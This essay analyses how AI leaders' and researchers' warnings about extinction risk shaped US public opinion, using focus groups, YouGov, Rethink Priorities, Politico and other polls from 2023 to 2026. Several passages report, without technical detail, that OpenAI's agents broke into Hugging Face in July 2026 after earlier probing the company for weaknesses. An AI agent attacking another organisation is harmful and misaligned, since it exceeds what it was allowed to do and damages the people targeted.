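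Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The results suggest that company leaders' warnings persuade only some people. In July 2026, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convinced liberals but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which made both liberals and conservatives take the danger more seriously. Engagious credits the use of a real example, after which talk of future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

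The explanation is plausible. A listener has to believe that Altman knows what he is talking about and has no hidden motive before she accepts his warning. But she can accept a report that a model broke into another company even from someone she dislikes, because that company and reporters can confirm it.

The evidence for it is weak, however. The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August participants may have been easier to alarm. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, dropping the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had gone badly in July, and adding the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction or a Hollywood film, which could have disarmed sceptics before they heard about Hugging Face. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*,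 *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

Even a perfect comparison of the two scripts would not have shown whether the messenger matters, because the August version also gave people new evidence. To test that, Engagious would have needed to attribute the same account of the incident to Altman in some groups and to a university scientist in others. The split between liberals and conservatives also needs confirmation from a larger sample. The Annenberg surveys found only a small ideological gap in views of AI scientists, although people may see three famous executives quite differently.

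### A costly admission or an advertisement

Listeners can interpret a warning from someone who is building AI as an admission or as an advertisement. They will see it as an admission if they think a chief executive would normally want to call the product safe, because frightening people can drive away customers, invite regulation and give opponents a quotation to use in court. In that case, an executive who says the product might kill everyone is like the speaker in the table who is biased towards reassurance, and the warning should be more convincing than a scientist's.

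An AI executive's warning counts as an advertisement if listeners think that fear helps the company. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that describing AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. According to Axios, this is a good way to raise money but "a scary pitch to consumers". The same warning can therefore help a company with investors and hurt it with the public, so whether it is an advertisement depends partly on whom the executive is trying to impress. Small competitors might add that a large company can more easily afford to comply with strict rules.

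By September 2026, the warnings' harm to the companies was easier to see. Axios described AI labs as panicking because the public disliked AI and both parties might rush to slow or stop it before the midterm elections. This makes it less plausible that leaders issue the warnings only as marketing, though a company can misjudge its own publicity, and executives who began warning years ago could not have known how voters would respond.

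Slingshot's respondents raised the more damaging objection. As Axios puts it, the obvious response to a warning about vastly more powerful AI is to ask why the companies are racing to build it. People usually judge what others believe by what they do, so building the technology makes the warning look insincere. Company leaders can answer that if they stopped, their rivals would build the same technology less carefully. That position is coherent and could be sincere, but someone who simply wanted to win the race would say the same thing, so it does little to restore trust.

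An employee who resigns in protest removes this contradiction by giving up pay and influence and no longer helping to build the technology. When a researcher who had been at Anthropic for only four months resigned with such a warning in September 2026, he dominated the national conversation, although Amodei had been saying similar things for years. Axios attributes the attention to the tone and timing of his message. His resignation may also have helped, but nobody has tested whether people find a former employee more believable than a current one.

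Americans were split between these two readings in the *Politico* poll, and such a split could hide a large messenger effect. Suppose half of an audience takes an executive's warning as an admission and the other half takes it as an advertisement. Based on the numbers in the table, the first half would move from 10% to 31% and the second from 10% to 13%, for an average of 22%. A university scientist with little apparent bias would move everyone to 25%. Researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that the speaker hardly mattered, even though the executive had strongly persuaded half the audience and barely affected the rest. To detect this difference, they would have to ask people what they thought the speaker stood to gain.

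## Public concern after prominent expert warnings

Experiments show how people respond to warnings they are paid to read. Finding out whether the real warnings changed public opinion requires comparing polls from before and after experts spoke out. Two polls from 2023 nearly allow this comparison. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults in April and about as many on 2 and 3 June, just after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction risk.

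### Before and after the 2023 statement

Both polls asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The share who worried only a little or not at all was 72% in April and 68% in June. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen person in June would be more worried than one in April about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It could not rule out that the true change was negligible.

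This is weak evidence that the statement had no effect. Many people would not have heard of it within four days. The April poll came after an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some AI development, so some people may already have been alarmed. The question also covered every kind of harm, so someone who began to fear extinction but stopped worrying about deepfakes could have given the same answer both times.

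In June, 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The results were similar when the pollsters asked about support instead of agreement, with 58% in favour and 22% opposed. They had not asked about the statement in April, so these figures cannot show whether anyone had changed their mind.

The pollsters later asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed with the statement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, which was the most common reason. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, 22% said it was not a threat yet, and only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Many people were therefore objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and some of them might still support action on AI. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% against 28%), and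 many comments named climate change, which the statement leaves out.

### How the wording changes the answer

In April, Rethink Priorities asked people to rate in words how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Sixty-six percent chose "not at all likely", presumably for the shorter period. In June, it asked instead for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average 26%, but the most common was only about 1%.

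These results are hard to reconcile if people have a fixed estimate in mind. In June, half of the public gave extinction a chance of 15% or more, but in April only about a third had chosen anything above "not at all likely". If opinions had stayed the same, at least 16% of the public would have called extinction "not at all likely" and then given it a chance of 15% or more. The longer period in the June question explains some of this, since a person can rule out extinction by 2033 and still fear it by 2100. The answer format probably explains some too. "Not at all likely" is an easy way to dismiss the idea, even for someone who would write 1%, whereas a percentage question prompts people to consider much higher numbers. An editor could have used the April poll to report that most Americans dismissed the danger, or the June poll to report that the typical American saw a 15% chance of it.

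In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In a Rethink Priorities poll the same month, only 4% of the public picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, 16% included AI. These results are compatible because a person can be concerned about several dangers and still think AI is the least likely of them.

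Simply naming a danger can also make people say they are concerned. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a specific event is more likely than a general one that includes it. AI researchers' answers about losing control of AI had the same inconsistency.

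### One question asked repeatedly

The best way to avoid these problems is to follow one pollster's question over time. Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
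| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

In the first poll, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 people about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the proposed pause, and only then about extinction. Critics suspected that the earlier questions had frightened people. YouGov moved or removed those questions in the second poll and got the same 46%, so asking them first apparently made little difference.

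Concern did not rise after the Center's statement. It was slightly lower by November 2023, according to YouGov (2023), and lower still a year later, when MarketingProfs reported the 36% figure. Chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point fall between samples of 1,000 and 1,110 people. But the first readings came shortly after the pause letter, when concern may have been unusually high, and there are no earlier readings to compare them with. The statement could also have slowed the decline. YouGov found that concern was back at 43% by June 2025.

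According to YouGov's latest figures, published in September 2026 in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If expert warnings caused the rise, they hardly affected conservatives. That would fit the Engagious focus groups, in which company leaders' warnings convinced only liberals. But people also take cues from politicians, and President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction. Liberals may have grown more worried partly because they associate AI with his administration.

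By then, the parties also differed widely on other questions about AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. There was little sign of a gap in August 2023, when about three-quarters of voters in each party told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). The questions differ too much to measure how far the parties have moved apart.

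### The polls of 2026

Several warnings about AI came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned the public. A researcher at an AI company put the risk at one in ten. Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that development should slow.

Pollsters soon asked Americans about the danger. The *Politico* poll of 13–15 September included a question on how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September, and a Quinnipiac poll came out on 30 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes an earlier poll by the magazine *The Argument*, conducted between 29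 May and 3 June.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Argument* | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters said it was likely |
| *Politico* | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" |
| CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
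| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development in the United States | 64% said it was too fast |

The polls in the first and fourth rows, taken four months apart, asked different groups different questions, so the change from 27% to 73% does not measure a rise in fear of extinction. The first poll asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, and the fourth asked all adults whether they were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

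The three *Politico* answers add up to 63%, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). "Fear" is too strong, because the poll asked how large the risk was, and 26 of the 63 points came from people who called it moderate. "Moderate" could also mean a 2% chance or a 40% one.

The CBS and AP-NORC results are even less direct evidence about extinction. An AI model that empties somebody's bank account would count as acting on its own to harm people, and a person can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity bills.

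Similar questions from different pollsters can produce a false trend. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May *Economist*/YouGov poll. If these figures were combined with AP-NORC's 64% into a single trend line, the September warnings would seem to have reassured people. But the three pollsters recruit respondents in different ways, which could easily explain the gaps.

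Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered.

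### Why these polls cannot isolate the warnings

A single result of 63% or 73% cannot show that concern rose. Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March poll, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The warnings therefore don't seem to have made people much more pessimistic about AI in everyday life, although they could have increased fear of extinction without changing that answer.

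Suppose a pollster had asked the same question about extinction on 1 and 15 September, and concern had risen by ten points. Coxon's and Amodei's warnings would be one of several possible causes. Another would be the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July; either or both may have made people more worried. Details of the break-in were still coming out in September. On the day the *Politico* results appeared, The Express Tribune reported that the agents had probed the company for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

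The effects of the break-in and the warnings are especially hard to separate because the break-in may have prompted the warnings. The polls would look the same whether the break-in alarmed experts, who then alarmed the public, or alarmed both groups separately. In the first case, both the break-in and the warnings contributed to the rise in concern, while in the second, concern would have risen without the warnings.

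Fear about jobs had also been growing for longer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). People who dislike AI for such reasons may answer any question about it more pessimistically, including one about extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections.

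In YouGov's polling, however, negative views had levelled off. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked again around the start of April. A pollster who found a jump in September therefore could not assume that it continued an earlier trend.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show who had become more worried. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes such a panel, in which 1,241 of the 1,320 people interviewed in June and July 2026 had also taken part in February and March. Researchers could interview the panel again after September and ask whether they had heard the warnings. Suppose concern rose by ten points among people who had heard of Coxon's resignation and by four points among everyone else. The six-point difference would still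 not measure the effect of his warning, because people who follow the news closely enough to know his name would also know more about Hugging Face.

A survey that happens to be in progress when an expert resigns could help narrow this down further. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. Both groups would have had months to hear about job losses and the break-in. The comparison would work only if the two groups were otherwise alike and no other big story broke that day, and it would miss any effect that took weeks to develop.

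### Questions that mention experts

Pollsters asking about expert warnings often repeat the warning to respondents. Telling people that technology leaders fear "profound risks" can influence their opinions, just as mentioning experts first can influence their guesses about what experts think. The results may better reflect the opinions of people who have just heard a warning than those of the public.

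Rethink Priorities tried to avoid this in April 2023 when it asked about the proposed pause. It said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it mentioned that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. YouGov had found 69% in favour and 13% against in its first poll, which cited more than 1,000 leaders and their fears and gave no opposing view. The samples and dates also differed, so the wording may account for only part of the gap.

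A split-sample test, a survey experiment in which the texts are different versions of one question, removes that uncertainty. YouGov ran one in its second April poll, with about a third of its 1,000 respondents in each group:

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments or names | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics' objections | 60% | 20% |

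YouGov's conclusion that the wording had little effect is a little too confident, because with groups this small, chance could produce a difference of about seven points between two versions. Naming the leaders might have raised support by ten points or not at all. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect.

The test shows that comparing polls can be misleading. The second version used the same wording as the first poll, yet support was eight points lower. That drop is twice the difference in support between naming the leaders and leaving them out. The questions that came before this one differed between the two polls, and the letter was slightly less recent news by the second.

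Nobody seems to have run a similar test on the Center for AI Safety's statement. One group of respondents could read the statement alone, while another also read that leading AI scientists and company heads had signed it. The difference in agreement between the two groups would show the effect of naming the signatories. A third group could answer a question about extinction without reading the statement, which would show whether reading it made people more worried. The test would not measure the effect of the real warnings, because people in every group would already have seen the same news.

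### Why few people vote on it

The clearest limit on public concern is that it rarely makes AI a priority for voters. In *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves only about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, while about 5% of the remaining voters named AI as a top issue. With figures rounded this much, the two shares are practically the same. Expecting AI to end humanity apparently made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a voting issue, and most of those who did treat it as one had other reasons, perhaps including jobs.

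The headline on Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which is unfair to some of them. A voter who cannot pay the rent may put prices and healthcare first and still care about extinction. When AP-NORC asked about priorities without making people choose between them, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

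Still, it is strange to expect extinction and rank it below the cost of living. Some people may say "likely" without thinking much about it, as the large effects of wording suggest. Others may expect extinction long after they have died. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI is already most common. The April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll fits this explanation, since daily worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting general harm from it than to expecting extinction.

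Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real, and compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. *The Argument* conducted its poll in late May and early June, before the September warnings and the later news about Hugging Face, which may already have made AI a higher priority for some voters. Asking the same two questions again would show whether it has become one.

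Voters also need to see a difference between the parties on an issue before they can vote on it. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Someone who trusts neither party could consider extinction the country's most important issue and still have no reason to prefer one candidate.
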